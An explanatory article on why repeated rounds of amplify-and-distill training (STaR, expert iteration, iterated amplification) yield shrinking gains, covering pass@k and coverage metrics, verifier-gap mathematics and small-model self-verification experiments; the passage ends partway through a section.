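# Diminishing returns in repeated rounds of amplify-and-distill training

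## How a model is trained on improved versions of its own answers, and how the gain per round is measured

Amplify-and-distill methods improve a machine-learning model by repeatedly training it on better versions of its own answers. The model first gets help, such as many attempts instead of one, a search procedure, a checker that throws out wrong answers, or a person who splits the question into easier parts. The help improves the answers but makes them slow and expensive to produce, so the model is then trained to give the better answers directly. The process repeats, starting from the improved model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and variants are common in training language models to solve mathematics and programming problems. How far the repetition can go matters for AI safety in particular, because Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed using many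 such rounds to build systems far more capable than people while keeping them tied to human judgment.

A club chess player improves in much the same way. With half an hour to study a position, she finds a better move than the one that first came to mind. After a few hundred evenings of this, the better move often comes to mind first. When she then studies a position for half an hour, she starts from better ideas and gets further than she used to.

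Her half hour of study corresponds to amplification, which produces better answers than the model gives unaided. The improvement in her first impressions corresponds to distillation, training the model to produce those better answers without the extra effort. One pass through both steps is a round. She gains from later rounds only if the next half hour of study is more useful than the last, or at least contains something she has not yet absorbed.

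### Three forms of the loop

In the simplest form, filtered self-training, a model generates answers and is then trained on those that pass a check. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave a language model a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. They kept the reasoning whenever the final answer matched the answer key, fine-tuned the model on it (that is, trained the already trained model further), and used the fine-tuned model to write the next batch. The verifier is whatever decides which answers to keep. In STaR it is an answer key; elsewhere it is software tests, a proof checker, a second model that gives scores, or the model itself. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, sampled 32 solutions for each mathematics problem where STaR took one, and kept at most ten correct solutions per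 problem so that easy problems would not crowd out hard ones. Both groups fine-tuned the original model afresh in every round, so earlier rounds affect the new model only through the data. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a problem the model never solves produces no training text, so for those problems they showed the model the correct answer and asked it to reason towards it.

Expert iteration gets its better answers from a search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it on the board game Hex. A neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself to produce positions. In each position a tree search, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations and picks a move. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's moves, then guides the next search towards promising ones, which makes that search stronger. AlphaGo Zero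 has the same structure, with a network that learns to predict the outcome of 1,600 steps of search. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called the program a proof of concept for the strategy he was proposing.

Two quantities set the pace of expert iteration, as Anthony and colleagues observe. One is how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice. The other is how close the next apprentice comes to the expert it imitates. Write a(t) for the model's score after round t, and e(t) for the score of the amplified system built from that model. Then the gain in the next round is

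a(t+1) − a(t) = [e(t) − a(t)] − [e(t) − a(t+1)],

that is, the lead of the amplified system minus the part of the lead that training fails to pass on. The chess player stops improving if half an hour of study turns up nothing she had not seen at once. She also stops if she finds good moves and cannot make them stick. The same bookkeeping applies to every form of the loop, and a curve of a(t) alone leaves open which of these happened.

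Iterated amplification, usually called IDA (iterated distillation and amplification), uses a person where expert iteration uses a search algorithm. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write H for the person, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the person working with several copies of X. H breaks a question into subquestions, copies of X answer those, and H combines the results. X then learns to predict the team's answer from the question alone. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a collection of servers and routers, which a person could split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Since a person's time is scarce, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate H.

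IDA differs from expert iteration and STaR in its standard of success. A game of Hex has a winner, and STaR has an answer key. IDA is meant for questions with neither, so its only standard is how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. OpenAI says that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while IDA builds one from scratch. IDA also differs from much current work in the role it gives humans. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "self-improvement" for loops that run without continuous human supervision, whereas the human contribution is central to IDA.

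Christiano and colleagues described the hope behind IDA in 2018. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively alone, and X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X for those and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. At every stage the team is only "modestly smarter than X working on its own", and X "chases this moving target". X can learn even from inefficient teamwork, such as ten copies that together do 10 percent better than one. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

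The growth is exponential because the helpers are nested. Suppose that H always asks three subquestions and that X imitates perfectly. After one round, X stands in for one person. After two rounds, it stands in for a person with three such helpers, or four people in total. After three rounds, it stands in for a person with three helpers worth four people each, or thirteen in total. After ten rounds, the total is 29,524. Perfect imitation is an idealisation, and Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme only on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in the role of H. The proposal rests on the premise that people can usefully split real problems in this way.

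The word "amplification" has a second, nearly opposite use. In research on reinforcement learning for language models (training by reward), it often means making a behaviour the model already has more frequent. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses "amplify" and "sharpen" side by side for this, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) discusses the view that such training mainly amplifies existing preferences, and *Select and Improve* (2026) uses the term "strategy amplification". From here on, "sharpening" refers to this second meaning, and "amplification" keeps its meaning from IDA. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) defines sharpening as concentrating probability on solutions that are already readily available, and contrasts it with uncovering successful behaviour that the model rarely shows.

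### The shape of the curve

From round to round, a score can rise by about the same amount (steady gain), rise by less each time (shrinking gain), stop rising measurably (plateau), or fall after earlier gains (reversal). The first three are harder to tell apart than these definitions suggest.

Suppose a model gets 60 percent of a test right, then 80, 90 and 95 percent in successive rounds. Each round halves the error rate, so progress is steady by that measure, even though the gains shrink from 20 points to 10 to 5. After two more rounds, the curve will probably look like a plateau. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. On a test of that size, the step from 95 to 97.5 percent is about four problems, and the next step is about two. Luck in the sampling can easily hide a gain of two problems.

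Readers can also miss a speedup if they look only at accuracy. When accuracy rises from 60 to 70 to 80 to 90 percent, each round adds 10 points, but the share of remaining errors removed grows from a quarter to a third to a half.

Neither scale is right in general, and it helps to check what score the gains are approaching. Gains of 20, 10, 5 and so on, starting from 60 percent, approach 100. Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, starting from 40 percent, approach only 60. The gains halve each round in both cases, but the first loop slows because few test questions are left to get right, while the second slows for some other reason and levels off 40 points below a perfect score. The difference lies in the headroom, the distance between the present score and the highest score attainable. Headroom is often smaller than it looks. If 4 percent of the entries in an answer key are wrong, a perfect model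 scores about 96, and a model at 95 has about one point left to gain, not five.

A reversal is easy to miss when it lowers an ability that the plotted score doesn't measure. The most common candidate is the model's ability to solve a problem given many tries.

### Pass@k, coverage and headroom

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers report more than one success rate. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt, averaged over attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all problems.

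In practice p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues draw n ≥ k samples per problem (they used n = 200), count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. Using the observed success rate in place of p gives a biased estimate.

Coverage is the set of problems a model can solve given many attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measures its size as the fraction of problems that at least one generated sample solves, which amounts to pass@k at a large k.

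A small example shows why both numbers are needed. Chen and colleagues present three HumanEval problems that one version of their model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per try. The first row below describes that model as if these three problems were the whole test. The other two rows describe hypothetical successors to it.

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Headroom in pass@1 |
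|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 36% | 63% | 80% | 64 points |
| After, narrower | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 50 points |
| After, broader | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 50% | 88% | 100% | 50 points |

Both successors gain 14 points of pass@1, so pass@1 alone can't distinguish them. But the narrower one now solves problems 1 and 2 more reliably and no longer solves problem 3, so it has sharpened but lost coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) subtracts the original model's pass@256 from the trained model's. RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. With 100 tries in place of 256, the difference is −13 points for the narrower successor and +20 for the broader one.

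Coverage also determines which problems can supply training data for the next round. Filtered self-training with k samples per problem gets training text only from problems with at least one correct sample. With a reliable verifier, the expected share of such problems is pass@k on the training set. The narrower model in the table can therefore still improve by solving problem 2 more consistently, which would raise its score towards 67 percent. It cannot go beyond that because it has no correct answers to learn from on the remaining third of the test. The original model has 64 points of headroom. Sharpening could in principle gain about 44 of them, the gap between pass@1 and pass@100. The other 20 require correct answers that do not appear in 100 samples.

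The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, is a matter of judgment, and a very large k can mislead. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe probability problems whose answers take only 30 values. A program that picked one of the 30 at random would reach about 97 percent at pass@100 without doing any mathematics. They propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. With the share set at one half, the narrower model in the table scores 67 percent and the broader one 33 percent, so the ranking reverses. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a k between 2 and 32 for similar reasons, although 32 attempts would usually be too few to solve a problem like the third one in the table.

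Sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, also affects the measurement. More variety helps when the model gets many tries, and Chen and colleagues advise tuning the temperature separately for each k. A comparison of two rounds at one fixed temperature may partly reflect which model that temperature suits better. Even a clean rise in pass@k does not prove that a model has found a new way of reasoning. Matrenok and colleagues call such metrics the clearest practical proxies available, which seems about right.

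### What can fake a gain or a plateau

Part of the first round's gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from greater ability. An automatic checker that accepts only "12" will mark "the answer is twelve" as wrong. A model trained on answers that passed the checker learns the accepted format within one round, which raises its score. The format needs learning only once, so the measured gain is much smaller in the second round, even if the model's grasp of the subject improved by the same modest amount in both. A fair baseline is the original model's score with a few correctly formatted examples in its prompt, or with a checker that accepts more formats.

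Later rounds also tend to get more training. Anthony and colleagues describe a version of expert iteration that pools the data from all earlier rounds, so the dataset grows with each round. Zelikman and colleagues begin with 40 training steps and add 20 percent each round, reaching about 206 steps by the tenth. Improvement under such a schedule may come from the repetition, the extra data or the extra training. To control for this, Singh and colleagues compared several ordinary rounds with a single round that used three times as many sampled solutions per problem, a comparison that more experiments of this kind could use.

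Scores on a saturated test plateau even if the model is still improving. Anthropic notes in a 2025 list of research directions on its Alignment Science Blog that many capability benchmarks saturate quickly and then fail to provide a continuous signal. Switching to a harder test solves this, but scores from before and after the switch are not comparable. Making the questions harder during training has a similar effect, and can make the model appear to get worse when it hasn't.

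The measured gain also depends on which round is reported. Zelikman and colleagues run their loop until performance saturates and report the best results. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a system that rewrites computer-checked proofs, the selected round differs from one metric to another. Selecting the best round is reasonable for someone who wants the best model, but it biases the measured gain upwards because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. If five rounds are equally good and the test has a random error of one point, the best score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Choosing the round on one set of problems and reporting its score on another removes that bias, but still leaves out the rounds after the peak, where any reversal would appear.

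## Mathematical models of the gain from each round

How much a round can improve the model depends on how much better the amplified answers are than the model's own. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this difference and uses it to bound the improvement. Its framework covers loops that amplify by generating many answers and favouring those a verifier scores highly.

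They write f for the model, which gives each possible answer y to a question x some probability f(y|x). J(f) is the average quality of its answers. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, J(f) is simply accuracy. The verifier's score for an answer determines a weight w(x, y), and the reweighted distribution is

f[w](y|x) = f(y|x) · w(x, y) / (the sum of f · w over all answers to x).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time, and the verifier gives right answers three times the weight of wrong ones. Right answers then have a total weight of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and wrong ones 0.6, so the reweighted distribution is right 67 percent of the time. The difference is the generation-verification gap,

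gap = J(f[w]) − J(f),

which is 27 points here. Nobody has trained anything yet. The next model, f(t+1), has to learn to imitate the reweighted distribution, and its quality may miss the target by up to some distillation error ε. Hence

J(f(t+1)) − J(f(t)) ≥ gap − ε.

If the amplified system scores 67 percent and training brings the model from 40 percent to 60, the gain is 20 points and the distillation error is 7. The calculation is the same as before, with J(f[w]) as the amplified system's score. The gap between the model's score and the amplified system's is useful because researchers can measure it before training, so it excludes any improvement from learning the format.

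For a single question, the gap equals the covariance of weight and quality, divided by the average weight. The gap is therefore positive only if better answers tend to get more weight. It is zero if the verifier can't distinguish the answers or if they are all equally good.

### A fixed filter works once

In the simplest case, the verifier passes or rejects each answer, so every weight w is 1 or 0. Suppose a model gives the correct answer A 40 percent of the time and the wrong answers B and C 20 and 40 percent of the time, and the verifier passes A and B but rejects C. After filtering, 67 percent of the remaining answers are A and 33 percent are B. If the next model imitates this distribution perfectly, it never produces C, so filtering its answers removes nothing. More generally, applying the filter twice multiplies each answer's probability by w², which equals w when w is 0 or 1. The gap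 is therefore zero after one round, although the model is still wrong a third of the time.

Imperfect distillation spreads the same gain over more rounds. If each new model closes only half the distance to the filtered distribution, accuracy runs 40, 53, 60, 63 percent, and approaches the same 67. A graph would show accuracy improving over several rounds, even though one round of perfect distillation would reach 67 percent.

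A loop with a fixed checker can keep improving for other reasons. Training on some questions may help the model answer others that had no passing answers in the first round. The filter may also get stricter, for instance by keeping the best tenth of each new batch instead of everything above a fixed score. The derivation does not rule out either effect, because it assumes a single question and an unchanging filter.

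### A verifier that some wrong answers fool

Most verifiers are not this consistent. Suppose instead that each answer passes with some probability q, which depends on the answer but not on the round. Each round multiplies an answer's weight by q, so after t perfectly distilled rounds its weight is its starting share times q^t. Dividing each weight by the total gives the new shares.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, and the correct answer passes with probability 0.8. The model gives a plausible wrong answer 20 percent of the time, and this passes with probability 0.9, perhaps because it is tidier. The other 50 percent of its answers are obviously wrong and pass with probability 0.1. After one round the three weights are 0.24, 0.18 and 0.05, which add up to 0.47, so the correct share is 0.24/0.47, or 51 percent.

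| Rounds completed | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Obviously wrong | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 47% |
| 1 | 51.1% | 38.3% | 10.6% | 76% |
| 2 | 53.5% | 45.1% | 1.4% | 84% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 48.6% | 0.2% | 85% |
| 4 | 48.3% | 51.6% | 0.0% | 85% |
| 10 | 31.6% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 87% |

The same mechanism produces the early gain, the plateau and the reversal. The share of correct answers rises as long as they pass more often than the model's average answer. Correct answers pass 80 percent of the time, while the average pass rate starts at 47 percent. Once the obvious errors are gone, the average rises above 80 percent, and the share of correct answers starts to fall as the one wrong answer that passes more easily replaces them. The average pass rate never falls, so a developer who tracked only that rate would miss the reversal.

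Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved general versions of these results in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They study image generation, where a user picks one of several images and the next model trains on the picks. When the user chooses from very many images, each round multiplies an image's probability by a factor that depends only on how much users like it. This factor plays the role of q above. They show that the factor's average rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance among the model's current outputs. In the example, the pass rate rises by exactly the variance of q divided by its mean. Each round reduces the variance left for the next, and the gains shrink from 29 points to 7 and then 1.

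In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. This is a good result if the reward measures what one wants, but in the table it produces a model that always gives the plausible wrong answer. Ferbach and colleagues also show that mixing reference data, such as real images, into every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of that data while still raising the reward above its starting level.

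A theorem in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the table. The paper analyses a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. In its basic model, the verifier passes all correct answers at one rate and all wrong answers at another. The direction of learning depends only on the first rate minus the second, known as Youden's index. If this is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100 percent, and verifier errors only slow the climb. Gains shrink even with a perfect verifier, because progress on a question is fastest when the model being trained gets it right about half the time.

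In the example, correct answers pass 80 percent of the time and wrong ones 33 percent on average, so the index starts at +0.47. But the wrong answers that survive a round are mostly the ones that pass easily, so the pass rate for wrong answers rises to 73 percent after one round and 88 percent after two. The index falls to +0.07 and then to −0.08, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Rad and colleagues allow the pass rates to drift, and say that their equation then gives only the direction of change at each moment. The prediction of eventual success holds only if the index stays positive, which a measurement at the start of training cannot guarantee.

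They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems with randomly falsified test results. The model's accuracy began at about 13 percent. It rose to 20.8 percent with correct verdicts and to between 14.6 and 16.0 percent with an index of 0.3, barely changed with an index of zero, and fell to 0.2 percent with an index of −0.1. This is good evidence that the sign of the index matters. However, the runs covered only two passes through the data, too few to show that noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy. Because the falsification was random, it also favored no wrong answer over another, so the runs did not test the kind of bias that causes the reversal in the table.

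All these calculations treat the shares as exact, but a real loop draws a limited number of samples. The chance that an answer with probability p never appears in k samples is (1 − p)^k, the formula behind pass@k. A correct answer with a probability of 0.005 therefore has a 61 percent chance of never appearing in 100 samples. If it didn't appear and the next model matched the sample exactly, its share would be zero, and no verifier could restore it, because zero times any pass rate is zero. Answers can be lost this way in every round, and rare ones are the most at risk. Neural networks seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a lost answer becomes harder to find rather than impossible.

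### When the verifier improves too

If the model judges its own answers, training may change the judge as well. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with two coupled equations. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, measures how improbable the model finds its own answers on average (the negative logarithm of their probability). The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same measure for answers that the model has selected from several attempts, using its own scores. Lower is better for both. With G = U_s − U_v for the gap between them, the equations are

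dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, where E ≈ kG − b.

Time t counts training epochs, which correspond to rounds here. E is the pressure to improve, and it grows with the gap. The constants α and β set how strongly E moves the solver and the verifier, while k and b describe how E depends on the gap (k here is not the number of samples). Subtracting one equation from the other gives dG/dt = −(α − β)E. If α is larger than β, the solver catches up with the verifier and the pressure drops, so the solver and verifier both level off exponentially, improving quickly at first and then more slowly.

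If the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6, with α = 0.5, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0, then U_s(t) = 0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.4t). The solver improves by 0.165 in the first epoch, 0.110 in the second and 0.074 in the third. Each gain is 67 percent of the one before, and U_s approaches 0.5. If the verifier did not improve (β = 0), the limit would be 0.6, the verifier's starting level, so the last 0.1 of the solver's gain comes from the verifier's improvement.

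A larger initial gap between solver and verifier lowers the final uncertainty, by an amount that depends on which model's starting uncertainty changes. Starting the verifier at 0.5 instead of 0.6 lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.375. Starting the solver at 1.1 instead of 1.0 lowers it to 0.475. The weaker solver ends up with less uncertainty because the larger gap makes the verifier improve more. Sun and colleagues' corollary, that the final uncertainty changes by −β/(α − β) per unit of initial gap, describes this second case. The apparent benefit of a weaker solver seems more likely to be a side effect of keeping α and β constant than a reason to begin with a worse model.

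Sun and colleagues tested the equations by running ten epochs of self-improvement on small Phi and Llama models, mostly on mathematics problems. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves fit the changes in uncertainty closely (R² above 0.9) in all four combinations of dataset and verification method. This is not a demanding test, because a curve with three adjustable constants will usually fit ten or so smoothly falling points well, and other levelling-off curves might fit equally well.

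Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning that they chose equations to match observed behaviour rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. The levelling-off also follows partly from their assumption that α is greater than β. If the two were equal, the gap would never close and the solver would improve at a constant rate forever. The model therefore describes how a plateau arrives when the solver learns faster than the verifier, but gives no independent reason to expect the solver to learn faster.

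Another difficulty is that a model can have zero uncertainty and still be wrong, if it gives the same wrong answer with complete confidence. In these experiments accuracy did improve as uncertainty fell. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30 to 45 percent on the training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions. The plausible wrong answer in the earlier table shows how uncertainty could fall without accuracy improving.

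Sun and colleagues also extended the equations to loops that receive limited outside help, and concluded that the timing of the help should hardly matter. They tested this by adding answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, in the first epoch, in the eighth epoch, or evenly throughout. The table gives final accuracy on the training problems of MATH and of GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

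| Outside answers | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 49.2% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| First epoch | 46.3% | 53.5% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| Evenly spread | 46.6% | 52.7% | 88.4% | 88.2% |
| Eighth epoch | 45.8% | 51.3% | 88.9% | 87.2% |

The outside answers helped on MATH but made little difference or did slight harm on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 91 percent and its answers could add little. The differences between schedules are a loose confirmation at best. Sun and colleagues describe them as slight, but for Llama on MATH, early help beat late help by 2.2 points, when help added only 3.4 points on average.

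### What repetition can add without new information

Song and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect a loop to keep improving indefinitely without new information. Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, is simple enough to make that intuition precise, but the results vary more than one might expect.

Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, studied a loop without amplification. A model learns from noisy labels, and then a new model of the same kind learns from a mixture of the old model's predictions and the original labels. The loop adds no new data, but they prove that for some problems the best model from repeated rounds has an error up to r times smaller than the best model from a single round, where r is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary.

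The gain comes from fitting less noise. Standard regularised regression shrinks its estimates towards zero, by an amount that depends on how strongly the data vary in each direction. Each extra distillation step adds one adjustable setting to this shrinkage. If the data vary in r directions, r well-chosen steps achieve the lowest error possible with any number of steps. The largest gains require the true relationship to lie along one direction and the data to vary by different amounts in different directions. If the data vary equally in all directions, extra steps do not improve on standard regularised regression.

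The gains don't always shrink from step to step before that point. On an air quality dataset, one step of self-distillation reduced the test error only from 2.01 to 1.99, but the best two-step version reached 1.06. On a household energy dataset, neither one step nor two helped.

Reusing the original labels is essential here. Pareek and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Mobahi and colleagues, where each model learned only from its predecessor's predictions, and a few steps helped but more did harm. In regression, for example, suppose every model keeps 90 percent of its teacher's estimate in a strong direction and 50 percent in a weak, noisy one. The first few steps mostly remove noise, but five steps after the first model, only 0.9^6, or 53 percent, of the estimate in the strong direction remains.

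Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, asked how much fresh real data a loop needs if the rest of its training data comes from the previous model. They use a stripped-down language model that estimates the probability of each possible next word by counting. Let R_t be its expected squared error after round t, n_t the number of training examples in that round, and s_t the share of them that are fresh and real. They prove that

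R_t = (n_0/n_t) R_0 + ((n_t − 1)/n_t) (1 − s_t)² R_(t−1).

The first term is the sampling error that each round adds, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is the error inherited from the previous model, which fresh data dilutes. Depending on the two, the loop can improve, settle at a fixed error or collapse. These are some of the long-run outcomes when the first model trains on 100 real examples:

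| Fresh real share per round | Examples per round | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 times the first model's |
| 10 percent | 100 | About 5 times the first model's |
| 50 percent | 100 | About 1.3 times the first model's |
| None | Growing very fast | Slightly above the first model's |
| 10 percent | Growing without limit | Falls to zero |
| Shrinking in proportion to 1/t | Growing in proportion to t² | Falls to zero |

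Without fresh data, the loop never produces a better model than the first, however many examples it generates. Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove a broader result for a single round. If the new training data depend on the truth only through the old data, and the learner knows how the new data were generated, then for any estimate based on the new data, some estimate based on the old data is at least as good.

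Some closed loops can still be useful. The theorem guarantees that a good estimate from the old data exists, but the original training method may not find it. In Pareek and colleagues' loop, for example, repetition improves on the first model using the same labels. A language model may similarly contain information that it fails to use in a single quick answer. The theorem concerns information, while much of what amplification adds is computation. Still, repetition alone seems to do little for actual language models. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that naive training on self-generated text does not improve models larger than toy size, and that reported gains depend on prompts and filters designed by people.

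A verifier with its own knowledge can also add information. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a regression model that generates data, discards points too far from a verifier's predictions, and retrains on the rest. Filtering reduces random error but pulls the model's estimate towards the verifier's, which they call its knowledge center. They prove that, with growing datasets, the model's estimate converges to that point. A stricter verifier makes it converge faster, but to the same point.

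Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's best guess is 0.3, and each round halves the model's distance from that guess. A model that starts at −1 moves to −0.35, −0.03, 0.14 and 0.22. Its error nearly vanishes after two rounds and then grows towards 0.3, because the model passes the true value as it approaches the verifier's guess. A model that starts at +1 moves to 0.65, 0.48 and 0.39, so its error keeps shrinking but levels off towards 0.3. The same biased verifier can therefore cause a reversal in one model and a plateau in another.

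Yi and colleagues saw the predicted convergence to a biased verifier's guess in a 60-round simulation. They then trained a small generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images and ran it for 40 rounds with a verifier trained on 60,000 images. Image quality improved quickly and levelled off fairly close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000, while weaker verifiers led to an earlier plateau or a decline. In a third test, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries for 15 rounds and also improved before levelling off. The filter in that test compared each summary with a human-written reference, so the result shows what a well-informed verifier can contribute but gives little evidence about a model that judges itself.

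### From the equations to real training runs

At least four mechanisms can produce a curve that rises and flattens: incomplete distillation of a single filter's gain, a verifier that accepts some wrong answers, a closing gap between solver and verifier, and convergence to a biased verifier. Other measurements might distinguish them. If distillation is the bottleneck, the amplified answers remain clearly better than the model's own. If the verifier is accepting wrong answers, the pass rate holds steady or rises while accuracy on an independent test stalls or falls. If the model has learned all it can from the verifier, a better verifier should restart progress.

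Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose monitoring how much new material each round's data contain. They fit a small language model to the previous round's text and measure how much worse it predicts the new text. If the model fits exactly, this difference equals how far the distribution of the data has moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) plus the change in its variety (the entropy). They tracked this measure through 15 rounds of R-Zero, a method that trains one model to write questions and another to answer them, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. The measure reached zero at round 3, accuracy peaked at round 4, and a clear decline began at round 9.

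That makes it a promising early warning, but it measures novelty rather than correctness. Computed from the shares in the three-answer example, it is +0.28 in the first round and −0.13 in the second. The second value is negative because the loss of variety outweighs the movement towards the right answer, even though accuracy still rises in that round.

Feedback between the parts of a loop is harder to model. The theorem of Rad and colleagues assumes a fixed set of questions. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) examined a self-play loop in which the model also proposes its own tasks, so a verifier's mistakes affect what the model practises on next. Youden's index stayed positive at every noise level below 1, which predicts learning in the fixed-question model. The loop nevertheless collapsed at a noise level of 0.40 on the kind of task it trained on, and at 0.70 across all tasks. The theorem is still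 correct, but its conditions do not hold in this kind of loop. Strictly filtering the tasks that entered the training data prevented the collapse, and none of the reward designs tested prevented it without that filter.

Results of this kind are most useful for showing what is possible and which conditions matter. A proof can establish that a pass/fail filter has nothing left to remove after one perfect round, or that early success is compatible with later decline. It cannot give the number of useful rounds for a particular language model, which depends on pass rates, distillation errors and learning speeds that must be measured. According to Yang and colleagues, the 2025 analysis RL-STaR proves that a loop like STaR converges to the best possible policy even if some faulty reasoning gets through, provided the original model is good enough to start the process. Whether a given model is good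 enough must also be determined by experiment.

The filtering models also cover only one kind of amplification. Reweighting can make an answer more common only if the model already gives it some probability. A search procedure, or a person working with several copies of a model, can assemble an answer that no single attempt would have contained. In IDA, each round also gives the person better helpers, so the identity w² = w does not limit how much the team can improve. However, a longer chain of subquestions gives errors more chances to spread.

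## Experiments in which the model is its own judge or teacher

A loop with no outside check on correctness shows how much a model can gain from what it already knows. This can work because recognising a good answer is sometimes easier than producing one. But when the model misjudges an answer, the mistake goes into the training data, and later steps in the loop may not remove it. Most of these experiments use open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and stop after three to ten rounds, so they are better evidence of what causes the first plateau than of what a much larger model could do in fifty rounds.

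### A model that checks its own mathematics

In the most careful experiment of this kind, Song and colleagues used the word problems of GSM8K to test Qwen-1.5, a family of open models from early 2024, in four sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters. They chose base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, partly because some newer models go through a round of self-improvement before release. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question, checked each answer once, and trained on the answers that passed.

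They compared several ways of checking. In multiple-choice checking, the model reads a solution and replies "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score is the probability it gives to "Correct". In written checking, it writes a justification of up to 50 words, then gives either a yes-or-no judgement or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, it compares answers in pairs until one remains. The table gives the generation-verification gap, which is the rise in accuracy from filtering alone, for two of these methods before any training.

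| Model | Accuracy | Gap, written yes-or-no check | Gap, multiple choice (best 30% kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | +4.1 points | +7.2 points |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | +1.8 points | −2.0 points |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | +3.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | +3.6 points | +4.8 points |

The gap was small from the start. Written checking offered 2 to 4 points, although the models had 25 to 47 points of room to improve. Multiple-choice checking did better for two of the models, but for the other two it did slightly worse than no filter.

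Song and colleagues then repeated the loop with written yes-or-no checks. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K, and within four on the harder MATH problems. The 72B model plateaued about as quickly as the 7B model, although its checks had at first recovered more of its missing accuracy (22 percent on an average question, against 14). Incomplete distillation cannot explain this plateau, because the gap measures the filtered answers and not the trained model. The gap shrank because the answers that passed the checks were by then hardly more accurate than those that failed.

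With multiple-choice checks, the 7B model's gap nearly disappeared after one round. Song and colleagues found that these checks greatly raise or lower accuracy on a question, while written checks raise it slightly on most questions. A check that settles most questions in the first round leaves little to improve in the second, as with the fixed pass/fail filter in the mathematical models.

After one round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than the filtered answers they had learned from, which should not happen if they were only imitating those answers. Part of the first round's improvement was only in format. Before training, scores were higher under a scorer that was lenient about format than under the standard one, and after one round the two agreed.

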